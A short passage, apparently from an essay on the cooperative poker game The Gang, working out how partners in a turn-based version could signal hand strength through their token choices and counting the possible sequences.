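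In a turn-based version of The Gang with four tokens, partners could replace the timing code with one based on their choices. Suppose they leave one token alone so that the game can't end too soon. On each turn, a player then has four options, which are to pass or to take one of the other three tokens. Seven turns allow 4⁷ = 16,384 sequences, more than the 7,462 different strengths of a five-card poker hand. Limiting each player to three turns would leave only 64 sequences, but would also give honest players fewer chances to work out who has the better hand.
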